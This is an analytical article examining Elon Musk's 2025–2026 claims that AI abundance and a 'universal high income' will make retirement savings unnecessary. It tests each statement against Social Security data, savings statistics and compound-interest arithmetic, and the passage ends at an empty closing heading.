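# Elon Musk's claims that AI will make retirement savings unnecessary, December 2025 to November 2026

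## Retirement saving, universal high income and Musk's views before December 2025

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, said repeatedly between December 2025 and November 2026 that people do not need to save for retirement. He expects AI and robots to make goods and services so plentiful that everyone will live well on a payment he calls a "universal high income". In a post on 29 October 2026, he called saving for the distant future pointless (Terzo, *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion*, 2026).

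The claim combines a forecast about technology with advice about money. In 2017, Musk was already predicting "abundance", his word for a state of plenty, almost nine years before he gave the advice to savers.

### How Americans pay for old age

Most retired Americans live on a mix of Social Security, the public pension, and their own savings. The Social Security Administration estimated the average payment to a retired worker at $2,071 a month in January 2026. By October, Terzo put it at $2,095. The agency's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026) sets out a rise that will take the average to about $2,170 a month, or some $26,000 a year. Most retirees also pay a premium of $202.90 a month for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. According to figures Terzo cites, 66% of retirees call Social Security their main source of income, while only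 36% of workers expect it to be a major one for them.

Social Security pays today's pensions from taxes on today's wages. According to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), about 185 million people paid in during 2025, and the programme took in $1,449 billion and cost $1,609 billion, with reserves covering the difference. The Trustees expect the retirement fund to pay full benefits until 2032, after which its continuing income would cover 78% of them unless Congress changes the law. Applied to the 2027 average benefit of $2,170 a month, that would leave about $1,690. A 40-year-old who stops saving would therefore depend on a pension with a projected shortfall. Because the pension is funded from wages, its income could also fall if Musk is right that paid work will become optional.

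Americans do most of their private retirement saving in two kinds of account. A 401(k) is a workplace plan in which the employer puts part of each pay cheque into investments and often adds money of its own. An individual retirement account, or IRA, is one that people can open for themselves. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, counted $19.2 trillion in IRAs at the end of 2025 and found that retirement assets of all kinds made up 34% of American households' financial assets.

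Those totals don't show how much the typical saver has. At Vanguard, a large manager of workplace plans, the average 401(k) held $167,970 in 2025, but the median was $44,115, according to Fox Business' *Americans' 401(k) balances hit record levels in 2025*. The median understates the savings of people with several accounts, but including workers with no savings lowers it sharply. PLANSPONSOR's *Retirement Account Balances Often 'Are Far Too Low' For a Secure Retirement* describes an analysis of Census Bureau data from December 2022 that found a median of $40,000 among workers with any savings in a workplace plan and $955 among all workers.

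The share of Americans without retirement savings depends on who is counted. Particle.news' *Fed Survey Finds $1 Million Retirement Accounts Remain Rare* cites Federal Reserve data showing that 54.3% of Americans have a retirement account, which leaves about 46% without one. Among private-sector workers, the wealth manager Apollo found that nearly half had nothing in a retirement plan, using April 2026 data from the older people's organisation AARP. Money Digest's *The Surprising Retirement Safety Net Almost Half Of American Workers Don't Have* breaks this down by age, reporting that 57% of those under 35 had no plan and 40% of those between 55 and 65 had no savings in one. Many Americans therefore already do what Musk recommends, though probably few do so because they expect robots to provide for them.

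Among households aged 65 to 74 with retirement savings, the median amount is roughly $200,000, according to Federal Reserve data. Withdrawing 4% of that a year, a common rule of thumb, yields $8,000, or $667 a month. That is far too little to live on alone, but it adds close to a third to what Social Security provides.

Saving is now also the default for many workers. Fox Business reports that 61% of Vanguard's plans enrolled employees automatically in 2025, up from 10% in 2006. A worker in such a plan who wanted to follow Musk's advice would have to opt out.

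### Why the decision comes decades early

A sum P that earns a real interest rate r (the return on savings after inflation) for n years grows to P × (1 + r)^n. Money saved earlier grows more because each year's return earns returns of its own. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,630 after ten years, $2,650 after twenty and $7,040 after forty.

The table assumes that a worker saves $3,000 at the end of every year until 65 and earns a constant 5% a year, a return that is illustrative, not guaranteed. The last column shows how much a late starter must save each year to have as much at 65 as someone who began at 25.

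| Starts at | Pays in | Has at 65 | Yearly saving needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $120,000 | $362,000 | $3,000 |
| 35 | $90,000 | $199,000 | $5,450 |
| 45 | $60,000 | $99,000 | $10,960 |

Musk expects his forecast to come true in about 10 to 20 years. A 25-year-old who stops saving to see whether he is right will find out at 35 or 45. If he is wrong, catching up will take nearly twice the original yearly saving from 35, or more than three and a half times as much from 45. The increase is smaller when returns are low. At a real interest rate of 2%, the same worker would need to save about $4,470 a year from 35, or $7,460 from 45.

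Someone close to retirement has fewer remedies. The main one is to claim Social Security later. Terzo puts the difference between claiming at 62 and at 70 at $1,080 a month for life. But most people who wait until 70 need wages or savings to live on in the meantime.

### Basic income and high income

Universal high income, Musk's replacement for retirement saving, is related to the better-known idea of a universal basic income. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, set at about the level of basic needs. The World Economic Forum's *Universal basic income has support from some big names* (2017) describes it as a standard amount that people receive "just for being alive". Governments would normally pay it.

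Like a basic income, a universal high income, as Musk uses the phrase, would go to everyone, but it would be large enough for a high standard of living. He has not published an amount, a date or a rule about who would qualify. When he used the term in 2023, McGlauflin and Abrams (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, noted that he had not explained how it differed from a basic income. He used it again at the Viva Technology conference in 2024, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years*, found no details there of how it would work. Journalists still blur the two terms. For example, Terzo's article of October 2026 describes the universal high income as covering everyone's basic needs, which is what a basic income does.

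The difference in size matters more to savers than anything else about the scheme. Social Security already gives most retired Americans a modest monthly payment, provided they or a family member have a work record, and people still save on top of it if they can afford to. A basic income at a similar level would leave them with the same reason to save. Only a payment that matched what they hoped to live on would remove that reason, so the advice depends on how high the income would be, which is the part Musk has specified least.

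### From Dubai to the Kamath podcast

In February 2017, Musk supported basic income, or at least thought it inevitable. He told officials at the World Government Summit in Dubai that automation would cause mass unemployment and make some form of universal basic income necessary. "I don't think we're going to have a choice," he said, according to the World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017). The Basic Income Earth Network (2017) published a fuller quotation, which contains an early version of the rest of his later argument. He said that output would be extremely high, that automation would bring abundance, and that "almost everything will get very cheap."

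In Dubai he said that he was describing what he thought probable, not what he wished for. People who get their sense of purpose from a job would have to find it elsewhere, which he called a much harder problem than money. In a 2018 post, which McGlauflin and Abrams quote, he wrote that a universal income would be necessary over time "if AI takes over most human jobs."

Musk began predicting a universal high income, rather than a basic one, on 2 November 2023, in a public conversation in London with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. He said there would come a point "where no job is needed". Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, quotes him as calling the arrangement an equaliser "because everyone will have access to this", meaning the technology. That sounds more like free use of a very capable machine than a monthly cheque, and access to a machine would not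 pay a retired person's rent. Musk was also more cautious in London than in his later advice. He compared AI to a genie that grants wishes, remarked that such stories usually end badly, and said the probability of AI going bad was "not 0%".

In November 2025 he returned to the theme three times in just over two weeks. On 14 November he spoke by video to a conference held by Ron Baron, a fund manager and long-time Tesla investor, and said Tesla's new goal was "sustainable abundance". Baron asked who would get what, and whether a stranger could move into his house. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Musk answered that robots would build anyone a house, or a castle, as long as the person did not insist on a particular location. That concession matters because location, such as being near grandchildren or a hospital, is most of what many retired people are paying for. Musk added that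 machines would satisfy every human want "in a benign scenario", but neither man mentioned saving for old age.

Five days later, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, he said that work would be optional within ten to twenty years. Rogelberg reports that he compared having a job to growing vegetables in the back garden, which some people do because they like it, even though going to the shop is easier. He also predicted that money would stop being relevant, but was less specific about when. Fox Business' *Musk predicts 'money will stop being relevant in the future'* (2025) quotes him as saying that this would happen "if you go out long enough" and if AI and robotics keep improving.

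His picture of that world comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, a science-fiction series about a society in which superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental tasks) looks after people who don't need jobs or money. Rogelberg points out that Banks called himself a socialist. Musk named the books at the forum, and again on a podcast with the Indian stockbroker Nikhil Kamath that appeared on 30 November, where he recommended them as the best imagining of this future he had read. He also placed them in a "far future". The novels begin with abundance already in place, so they offer no guidance on getting through the decades before it.

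Musk came closest to his later advice in the Kamath conversation. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he predicted that work would be optional in less than twenty years, perhaps in ten or fifteen, and conceded that people may one day replay the clip to show how ridiculous he was. He described money as a database for allocating labour. If machines do all the labour, he argued, there is nothing left to allocate, and in the long term money "disappears as a concept". When Kamath asked about storing wealth, Musk went further and said, "You can't really store wealth." He said people can only accumulate numbers that induce others to do things for them.

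Earlier in the same conversation, Musk had given Kamath conventional advice on long-term investing, so that remark was not necessarily a verdict on pension accounts. He had suggested finding a company with good products that are likely to improve, buying its shares, and not worrying too much about daily swings. Later they joked about the marshmallow test, the psychology experiment in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. Musk said he would take the one sweet now. Kamath then showed him a tattoo reading "delay gratification", and Musk called it good advice.

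His two forecasts also have different consequences for a saver. Under a universal high income, which is paid in money, savings would be unnecessary but would still buy things. If money disappeared, savings would be worthless. Musk gave a rough date for optional work but none for the end of money, and he did not say how much time would pass between the two.

A journalist was the first to apply the podcast remarks to savings. In *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, Royle (2025) told readers on 15 December that their retirement accounts might not matter for very long if Musk was right. The remarks she quoted were about work and money in general, and she made the connection to retirement accounts herself. That same month, Musk began to make the connection too, and to tell savers what to do about it.

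## What Musk said from December 2025 to September 2026

On 17 December 2025, Musk first told people not to save, in a reply on X, the social media platform he owns. He repeated the advice later that month while recording a podcast, which came out in January and made the advice famous. From then until the end of September 2026, he talked or posted about abundance, government cheques or the end of money at least six more times, but he does not appear to have repeated the advice.

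The table lists Musk's advice and his predictions separately, though news reports often treat them as one claim. Someone can believe that money will lose its importance one day and still pay into a pension, because the date is uncertain or because they may retire first.

| When he said it | Setting | On saving | On money and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Reply to Ray Dalio on X | No need to save | Universal high income, no date |
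| Late December 2025 (released 6 January) | Moonshots podcast | Retirement savings won't matter in 10 or 20 years | Falling prices, perhaps cheques |
| 22 January 2026 | Davos | Nothing | Abundance in a "benign scenario" |
| By early February 2026 | Remarks on the US national debt | Nothing reported | Bankruptcy without AI and robots |
| March 2026 (clip reposted 11 June) | Abundance Summit | Nothing | Money irrelevant "at some point" |
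| 17 April 2026 | Posts on X | Nothing reported | Federal cheques for unemployment |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | Nothing reported | Treasury cheques; money won't matter in 2036 |
| 29 September 2026 | White House | Nothing reported | Universal high income the likeliest result |

### The reply to Ray Dalio

The December reply was about Trump accounts, tax-favoured investment accounts for American children that Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. *Elon Musk says there will be 'no poverty' in the future* (Pringle, 2025) describes how rich donors then began adding to them. Michael Dell, the computer manufacturer, and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion. Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, then promised $250 each for about 300,000 children, starting in Connecticut, or about $75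 million in total. He said the accounts would teach children about money and put them on a path to financial independence.

Musk replied to Dalio's post that the donation was "certainly a nice gesture of the Dells", but that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money". He ended with "There will be universal high income."

Musk was polite about the gift but rejected the reason for giving it. Some later accounts report the opposite. InternetUA's *Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026), a Ukrainian report from November 2026, says he supported Dalio's post. There seems to have been only one exchange, though Musk's mention of the Dells in his reply to Dalio could suggest two. Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'* gives the same wording, day and Dalio post as Pringle does.

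This is the most absolute version of the advice. Musk gave no date or condition, and he didn't say "probably". His argument also applies best to savings like these. A child born in 2025 will turn 65 in 2090, so his forecast could come true decades late and still be in time for the child's retirement. At a constant real return of 5%, the government's $1,000 would have grown to about $23,800 by then, and on Musk's view nobody would need it. But Dalio had been talking about financial independence, not pensions. The child will turn 18 in 2043, near the end of the 10 to 20 years that Musk usually allows for his forecast, and might want the money well before old age.

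### The Moonshots conversation

The better-known version comes from Moonshots, a podcast that Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, hosts with the investor Dave Blundin. The episode came out on 6 January 2026, but Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity* (2026) dates the recording to December. The conversation fits that date, since Diamandis cites a mid-December survey and Musk refers to 2026 as next year. So Musk was probably speaking within about two weeks of his reply to Dalio.

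The three men talked for nearly three hours at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. According to The Singju Post's (2026) transcript, Diamandis wanted to give listeners "a dose of optimism" because a Pew survey had found that 45% of Americans would rather live in the past and only 14% in the future. Musk told him, "I'm not as optimistic as you are," but added that he was more optimistic than most people. When Diamandis asked how to reach universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk replied, "Why not both?" Blundin asked whether he was actually predicting both, and Musk said it seemed likely because so much change would frighten people.

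Later Diamandis asked him to explain the reasoning behind universal high income. Musk started by predicting that digital intelligence will exceed all human intelligence combined and that humanoid robots will outnumber people. He assumed a "benign scenario", in which the robots do whatever people want. He expected office jobs to go first because they only involve information, and he thought AI could already do half or more of them. He said people stay in these jobs because of inertia, which lasts until a company that uses more AI competes with one that uses less. He compared this to when "computer" was a job title and whole buildings of people calculated bank interest by hand. He said one laptop with a spreadsheet now outperforms all of them, and a spreadsheet with even a few cells calculated by hand could not compete with a fully automated one.

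This account describes how wages might disappear but not how people without wages would get what the machines produce. Diamandis asked about this repeatedly. "It's a good question," Musk said at first. A little later he said that he was open to ideas and that "it's not like I got this all figured out". He agreed with Diamandis that the scheme was not about taxing and redistributing. His best guess was that prices would fall because the output of goods and services would grow faster than the money supply.

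Diamandis tried again. He said that if companies made enormous profits with almost no labour costs, somebody would still need money to buy what they sold, and he asked whether the government would tax those profits and hand out the proceeds. Musk replied that he had "one side recommendation", which was "don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement". He explained, "In like 10 or 20 years it won't matter."

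Musk had just been asked where the money, or the free goods, would come from, and he gave the advice instead of answering. The advice depends on that answer, because a retired person with no savings would have to live on one or the other.

Diamandis said the other possibility was that "we're not going to be here". Musk then told them, "If any of the things that we've said are true ..."

Taken literally, the condition is far too easy to meet. They had said, among other things, that AI could already do half of all office jobs and that social unrest was likely. Both could be true while a 70-year-old still needed savings. Musk presumably meant the central forecast, that machines will make almost everything at almost no cost, which is a demanding condition.

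Moments later Blundin said that no one could predict how all this would unfold, and Musk agreed. "It's called singularity for a reason," he said, using a common name for the point at which technical progress becomes too fast to foresee. He said that the world had already entered the singularity and that he did not know what comes after it. His uncertainty is in tension with his recommendation about what people will need in 10 or 20 years.

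Musk was surer about AI itself. He expected 2026 to bring artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental tasks. He also said he was "confident" that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, which Blundin expected to happen much sooner. Even if Musk is right about 2030, by his own dates retirement savings would still matter for another five to fifteen years.

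Diamandis said he was worried about those years, the next three to seven, rather than the long run. "The transition will be bumpy," Musk replied, and he predicted radical change, social unrest and immense prosperity at the same time. Someone who was 60 when the episode came out would stop work during that transition, and people normally use savings to get through such a period.

When the conversation returned to payments, Musk was vague about the amount. He hoped that "the government can just issue people free money", and mentioned the cheques that Americans received during the Covid pandemic and a recent payment of $1,776 to members of the armed forces. The government could send people "random amounts of money", he said, so that "nobody's going to starve". Enough money to avoid starving is closer to a basic income than a high one. But earlier in the conversation he had said that universal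 high income meant everyone could have whatever they want.

He was much more specific about medicine. He said Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best human surgeons within three years, or four with a little margin. Everyone would then have better medical care than the president receives now, he said, and going to medical school would be "pointless". Cheap, excellent care would give people one less reason to save for retirement, because retired people use more medical care than anyone else, but they would still have to pay for food and housing.

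Musk also said that his optimism was partly a choice. He had been "quite pessimistic" and then decided to look on the bright side, because for quality of life it is better to be "an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right". This is harmless as a rule about mood but bad guidance for saving. In both of the cases he compares, abundance has failed to arrive, and only the pessimist has savings to live on.

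News coverage simplified what Musk said. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentioned the possible unrest and the loss of purpose but left out the condition Musk had attached. It reported that he was more optimistic than most, but not that he was less optimistic than his host. It also punctuated the main quotation so that "in 10 or 20 years" belongs to "retirement", which would mean Musk was addressing people who will retire in 10 or 20 years, most of them now in their forties or fifties. In the transcript from The Singju Post, the phrase gives the date by which savings will no longer matter, so the claim also applies to everyone younger. Musk's spoken words could be punctuated either way, but the transcript's version fits better with what he said next. Fortune first ran the article on 12 January and published a version of it again on 26 April, when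 readers could easily have mistaken it for a new statement.

### Davos and the national debt

On 22 January 2026, Larry Fink interviewed Musk at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Fink heads BlackRock, an investment company that manages a large amount of retirement savings. According to the Forum's transcript, he began by praising Tesla's compounded return of 43% since it went public. He said that more citizens should be investing, and asked the audience to imagine how much pension funds would have made by investing alongside Musk. Musk credited his team in reply, and did not say that pension funds would soon be unnecessary.

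He did repeat the forecast of abundance, again "in the benign scenario", and said that robots would eventually satisfy every want people could think of. Fink asked more than once whether the gains would be broad or narrow. Musk expected them to be broad because AI companies will seek as many customers as possible and the cost of AI is falling fast. That is a reason to expect cheap AI, but it doesn't show that people without wages could pay for everything else.

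One of Musk's examples bore directly on old age. He said that looking after elderly parents is difficult and expensive, that there are not enough young people to do it, and that a robot that could care for them would be wonderful. He expected Tesla to be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027. This idea is more modest than universal high income and easier to connect to a household budget, because people save partly to pay for care. A robot that provided care cheaply would reduce the amount they need, even if none of his other predictions came true.

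Fink also asked Musk to look 10 or 20 years ahead, the same range as in Musk's retirement advice. "I don't know what's going to happen in 10 years," Musk said. He did say that AI would be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031, a slightly less firm date than the 2030 he had given on Moonshots. He closed by repeating his line about the optimist and the pessimist almost word for word.

In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Musk as saying that "we are 1,000% going to go bankrupt as a country" unless AI and robots arrive, and that the United States needs enough time to build them first. He had said much the same on Moonshots. If he is right, his advice is riskier to follow. Should abundance come too late, a person who stopped saving would have no savings and would depend on a government that, by Musk's account, could not pay its debts. People who had saved would suffer too, particularly if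 they held government bonds, but they would probably have something left.

### The March conversation that resurfaced in June

Musk spoke to Diamandis again in March, by video, at Diamandis's Abundance Summit. In the transcript of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026), released on 17 March, he predicted that the economy would be more than ten times its present size in ten years. He called this a fairly comfortable prediction, provided that nothing like a third world war prevented it. Tenfold growth in ten years would require the economy to grow by about 26% a year.

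Diamandis asked Musk whether he had thought any more about how to get to universal high income. Musk gave much the same answer as before, that "we're basically just issuing money to people" while output grows so much faster than the money supply that prices fall. He warned against complacency, since "the future is a range of possible outcomes and they're not all great", and added an estimate that the chance of a great one is 80% or perhaps more.

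He had given the same figure almost two years earlier, at the Viva Technology conference in May 2024. Fox Business reports that he saw an 80% chance that people would not need jobs and would have everything they need, and said that in the negative scenario "all bets are off". Saving would not protect anyone against the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, but the remaining 20% presumably also includes milder disappointments, in which people grow old in something like today's economy and need money to live on.

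Musk also told Diamandis that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future", again pointing to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. He expected AI systems eventually to care about power and mass instead of human currency. Diamandis said it was ironic that money should lose its value just as Musk was becoming a multi-trillionaire. Musk replied, "Pretty much," and explained that his fortune was a percentage of the companies he had built, not money in a bank account. A retirement account that holds shares is also a stake in companies, though a far smaller one. If owning companies still has value after money loses its relevance, ordinary savers would have a reason to keep their shares too.

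This exchange became news in June. Diamandis posted a clip on X on 11 June. SpaceX floated on the stock market the next day, and the rise in its shares took Musk's wealth past $1.1 trillion. *Despite his new trillionaire status* (Rogelberg, 2026) described the clip as coming from "a recent conversation" and quoted Musk on money losing its relevance and on the irony of his wealth. The quotations closely match the March transcript, including the order of the replies. The clip is therefore almost certainly from the March exchange, and it doesn't show that Musk restated his view when he became a trillionaire.

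### Federal cheques

Shortly after midnight on Friday 17 April, Musk posted his most definite proposal so far. He wrote that a universal high income, "via checks issued by the Federal government", was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He added that there would be no inflation, because AI and robots would produce far more goods and services than the government would add to the money supply. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduces the post in full. The Washington Times (2026) counted more than 32 million views within hours. Musk pinned the post to his profile, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*.

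On Moonshots, Musk had hoped the government might manage to issue cheques, but now he was recommending that it do so. He still didn't mention taxes, and his sentence about inflation suggests that he expected the government to create the money, which fits his earlier agreement that the scheme would not be redistribution.

The post is about unemployment, and it is not clear whether retired people would be paid. The Washington Times read it as proposing payments to Americans who lose their jobs to AI. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* read it as proposing regular cheques for every citizen. The word "universal" favours the second reading. Under the first, a 70-year-old who retired years ago would get nothing, because AI did not take their job. Musk did not name an amount this time either.

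When other users asked how everyone could afford luxuries such as a penthouse, he replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", because output would be several orders of magnitude higher than today's. In November he had made a similar promise about houses, but had conceded that people could not all have the location they wanted. A penthouse is defined mostly by its location on the top floor. Growth of three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold, would also take 30 years at the tenfold a decade that he predicted in March. He may expect growth to speed up, since he called tenfold a minimum. If it does not, output will reach that level well after the 10 or 20 years in which he says retirement savings will stop mattering.

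### A date for the end of money

Musk first put a date on his prediction that money will lose its importance in July, in a 90-minute interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, at a Tesla factory in Texas. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports his view that within ten years robots will help create such "amazing abundance" that money will become meaningless.

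The reports later that month that money would not matter by 2036 all came from this interview. *Elon Musk Says Money Will Become Irrelevant Within a Decade* (Oluka, 2026) quotes him as saying "Money won't matter in 2036", and Fortune (2026) names the same interview as the source. Musk reasoned that people want money only for the goods and services it buys. *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'* (Kanchwala) quotes him as asking what anyone would need it for once machines supply more than "any human could possibly consume".

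Beddoes asked how societies would get through the change without mass job losses, greater inequality and political upheaval. She raised the possibility of higher taxes on capital or a basic income. Musk replied, "I think the Treasury should just simply issue people checks." She objected that printing money on that scale usually causes inflation. He answered that the government can create money "in the database" if output rises fast enough, and predicted that "deflation will be the issue, not inflation".

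The cheques and the 2036 date can both be right only if the cheques are temporary. Money is useful while it still buys things, so on this timetable a universal high income would matter mainly until 2036, and savings would too. Someone who retires in 2030 would still have six years of bills to pay before money stopped mattering, even if Musk were exactly right.

According to The Economist's description of its 23 July video, reproduced in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk also thinks AI will overtake all human minds combined in roughly five years, and he expects people to have lost control within a decade. If people are no longer in control by 2036, no government can guarantee retired people an income for life, and their comfort would depend on what the AI systems do. Musk seems to feel this uncertainty himself. He told Beddoes that he could go "from exhilaration to terror" about AI within a single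 day.

No report of the interview describes Musk advising people to stop saving. The link to retirement came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told Fox News on 27 July that he agreed with Musk that Americans would not need to save for retirement, according to Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026).

On 22 September, Barrington (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* that Musk had "just told a global audience" that Washington should send people money. Musk had proposed the same idea, Treasury cheques, to Beddoes two months earlier, so the article is weak evidence of a new statement.

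### Outside the White House

On 29 September Musk spoke to reporters outside the West Wing, with President Donald Trump beside him, after a lunch for technology executives. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI", short for superintelligence, which was the term Trump had signed into policy that day. Musk said the most likely result was an "age of abundance", with a universal high income instead of a basic one. Calling this the most likely result was a weaker claim than the "there will be" of his reply to Dalio, and closer to the 80% he gave in March.

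He again used medicine as his example, promising that everyone in the world could have better care than "anyone here, including me". A reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, and Stanciuc notes that about 26.7 million had no insurance at any point in the previous year. Medicare covers most people from 65, so the reporter's objection applies most to people who lose their jobs a few years before then. Someone who lost a job to AI at 60 would have to pay for five years of insurance, probably out of savings.

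Musk replied that "jobs are going to change", as they always have, and again cited the buildings full of people who once calculated interest by hand. In Washington the previous November, he had said that work would become optional. But jobs that only change still pay wages, and people who live on wages still have to save for when they can no longer work.

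## The October 2026 post and the November interview with Ron Baron

Musk wrote about saving again on 29 October 2026, ten months after he recorded the Moonshots podcast. The X user @battleangelviv had joked about justifying "questionable financial decisions" on the grounds that abundance was coming. The user advised against total recklessness but added that "most of it won't matter in a few years anyway". Musk replied that saving for the distant future was "pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance". *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions* (Dellinger, 2026) reproduces both posts.

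Musk posted his one-sentence reply at about 2 a.m. on the US East Coast, some two and a half hours after the joke, according to the time encoded in the post's ID number on X. *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars* (Landymore, 2026) also places it early on Thursday morning. He doesn't seem to have followed it up. InternetUA notes that he did not explain his position in detail, and reports from the next two weeks quote no second reply.

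### The wording of the post

In December 2025, Musk told Ray Dalio that there would be no need to save money at all. The October post is narrower, because it concerns only the distant future and does not rule out saving for a house deposit or an emergency. It is also more cautious than the joke he was answering, which was about the next few years. But "pointless" is harsher than the podcast's "don't worry", and Musk did not repeat the user's warning against recklessness.

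Musk gave no date, so readers have to decide what counts as distant. Retirement is surely distant for a 25-year-old. A 55-year-old will turn 65 in 2036, the year by which Musk had said in July that money would not matter (Ramesh, 2026, *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts*). It is unclear whether ten years counts as distant, and a 55-year-old has much less time to make up for a mistake.

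The sentence has no "if" in it either. "With the advent of" could mean that saving becomes pointless once abundance arrives, but then the post is close to a truism and gives nobody a reason to stop saving beforehand. Musk was replying to someone who was already careless with money because of what they expected, so he more likely meant that abundance is certain enough to act on now. SecurityLab's *Маск похоронил накопления на пенсию* (2026), a Russian report, takes the milder view that he was extending a long-term forecast, not giving practical advice to stop saving today.

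Musk did not mention retirement in the October post, but headline writers added it. The Argentine site iProUP's *Elon Musk dice que ahorrar para la jubilación no tiene sentido* (2026) has him calling retirement saving senseless, SecurityLab's headline has him burying pension savings, and InternetUA's has him urging people not to save for old age. The inference is reasonable, since retirement is the main thing people save for decades ahead, and he had named it himself on the podcast. But it changes the scope of his claim, which also covers a newborn's university fund or money meant for heirs, and may not cover a worker who retires in three years. Other headlines broadened the claim by dropping the word "distant".

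### How far it spread

The post had more than 2.8 million views and 4,000 comments after a day, according to the Vietnamese report *Elon Musk: 'Tiết kiệm tiền cho tương lai là vô nghĩa'* (VnExpress, 2026). That is a small audience for Musk, whose April post about federal cheques passed 32 million views within hours.

News sites in at least five languages then reported the post. On 13 November, two weeks after it appeared, iProUP presented it as Musk insisting on the point again. VnExpress said the post reaffirmed a view he had put forward many times. He had forecast abundance many times, but he appears to have only twice before advised people not to save, both times in December 2025.

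### Money and the national debt in October

Nine days before the post, Musk appeared on the first episode of *The Builders*, a podcast by his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to VnExpress, he said that traditional currency will still exist but no longer be important, and that people will measure value in mass and in power or energy. This is milder than what he told Nikhil Kamath in 2025, when he said money would disappear as a concept. If dollars survive in some minor role, so do retirement accounts, and how much an account can buy depends on what it holds. If things are priced in energy, a share in a company that owns power stations might do better than a bond that pays a fixed number of dollars.

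Musk also told Isaacson that only AI and robots could solve the national debt, and that the country would not do it "by trying to save our way there". According to SecurityLab, the reasoning is that automation makes the economy and the tax base much larger, so a debt of more than $40 trillion shrinks relative to them. This works only if the government still collects taxes in dollars and lenders still want to be repaid in dollars. A retired person's savings would matter in that economy too, so the argument does not support the advice Musk gave later that month.

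### The conversation with Baron

On Friday 6 November, eight days after the post, Musk spoke to the fund manager Ron Baron for an hour at Baron's annual investment conference in New York. *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference* (Rogers, 2026) reports that Musk appeared by video link at the Metropolitan Opera House. The event is easy to confuse with their conversation of 14 November 2025. Baron hosted both, and Musk joined remotely and said that people would be able to have castles each time.

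Rogers's article, in a trade publication for financial advisers, is almost entirely about data centres in space. Musk guessed that SpaceX would launch its first Starmind computers, designed with the chipmaker Nvidia, in the third quarter of 2027. He expected significant volume in 2028 and very large volume in 2029. He argued that there is not enough power on the ground to add hundreds of gigawatts of computing a year, while solar panels in orbit can face the sun all the time. He also expected the Starship rocket to cut the cost of reaching space by a factor of 100 or more.

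These plans concern the supply of computing power, which all of Musk's other predictions depend on. He gave no comparable schedule for household incomes. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* (2026), based on an extract of the talk, found no date for when people would receive the castles, the incomes or the medical care.

The fullest account of those promises is 凤凰网's *马斯克描绘AI时代的“童话”* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a report by Business Insider. Musk said digital superintelligence would meet every human need with capacity to spare, and could make someone a castle as a "side project". He said everyone would have an extremely high income and better medical care than the best available today, and that the present monetary system would look as primitive as shell money.

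Musk promised everyone a very high income and predicted in the same talk that today's money would look obsolete. These claims are consistent if he expects a better kind of money to replace dollars, as coins replaced shells. In that case, savers would need to know whether they could exchange their dollars for the new money, and on what terms.

*Abundancia sin límites* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, quotes Musk as promising an extremely high universal *basic* income. The word "basic" is absent from the IBTimes UK and 凤凰网 reports. It probably came from the translation, since Musk had deliberately contrasted a high income with a basic one at the White House five weeks earlier.

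凤凰网 also reports that he expects superintelligence to double the efficiency of office workers and make the world economy grow rapidly by 20% to 30%. It does not specify whether that is a yearly rate. If it is, the economy would be between 6 and 14 times as large after ten years, in line with the tenfold growth he predicted in March. If it is a single gain, it equals about six to nine years of ordinary growth at 3% a year, and people would still need to save for old age. His March forecast suggests a yearly rate, although a doubling of office efficiency sounds like a single gain.

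The robot estimate has a similar problem. Musk said that a humanoid robot could be five times as productive as a person because it would work faster and need no holidays, meals or toilet breaks. On that basis, 20 to 30 million robots would match the output of everyone now working in the United States. The arithmetic is roughly right at the upper end, since 30 million robots would do the work of 150 million people and about 160 million Americans have jobs. But if people kept working too, the robots would only double today's output, which would make the country rich but not rich enough for everybody to have a castle.

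None of these four reports mentions Musk discussing savings in the interview. 凤凰网 mentions his retirement advice only as background, to explain why many people doubted his earlier predictions. Rogers's readers advise people on saving, so a new call to stop saving would have been an obvious story for them. Its absence from Rogers's report is some evidence that Musk did not make one, though not strong evidence, because four short articles can cover only a small part of an hour's conversation.

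### Baron's financial stake

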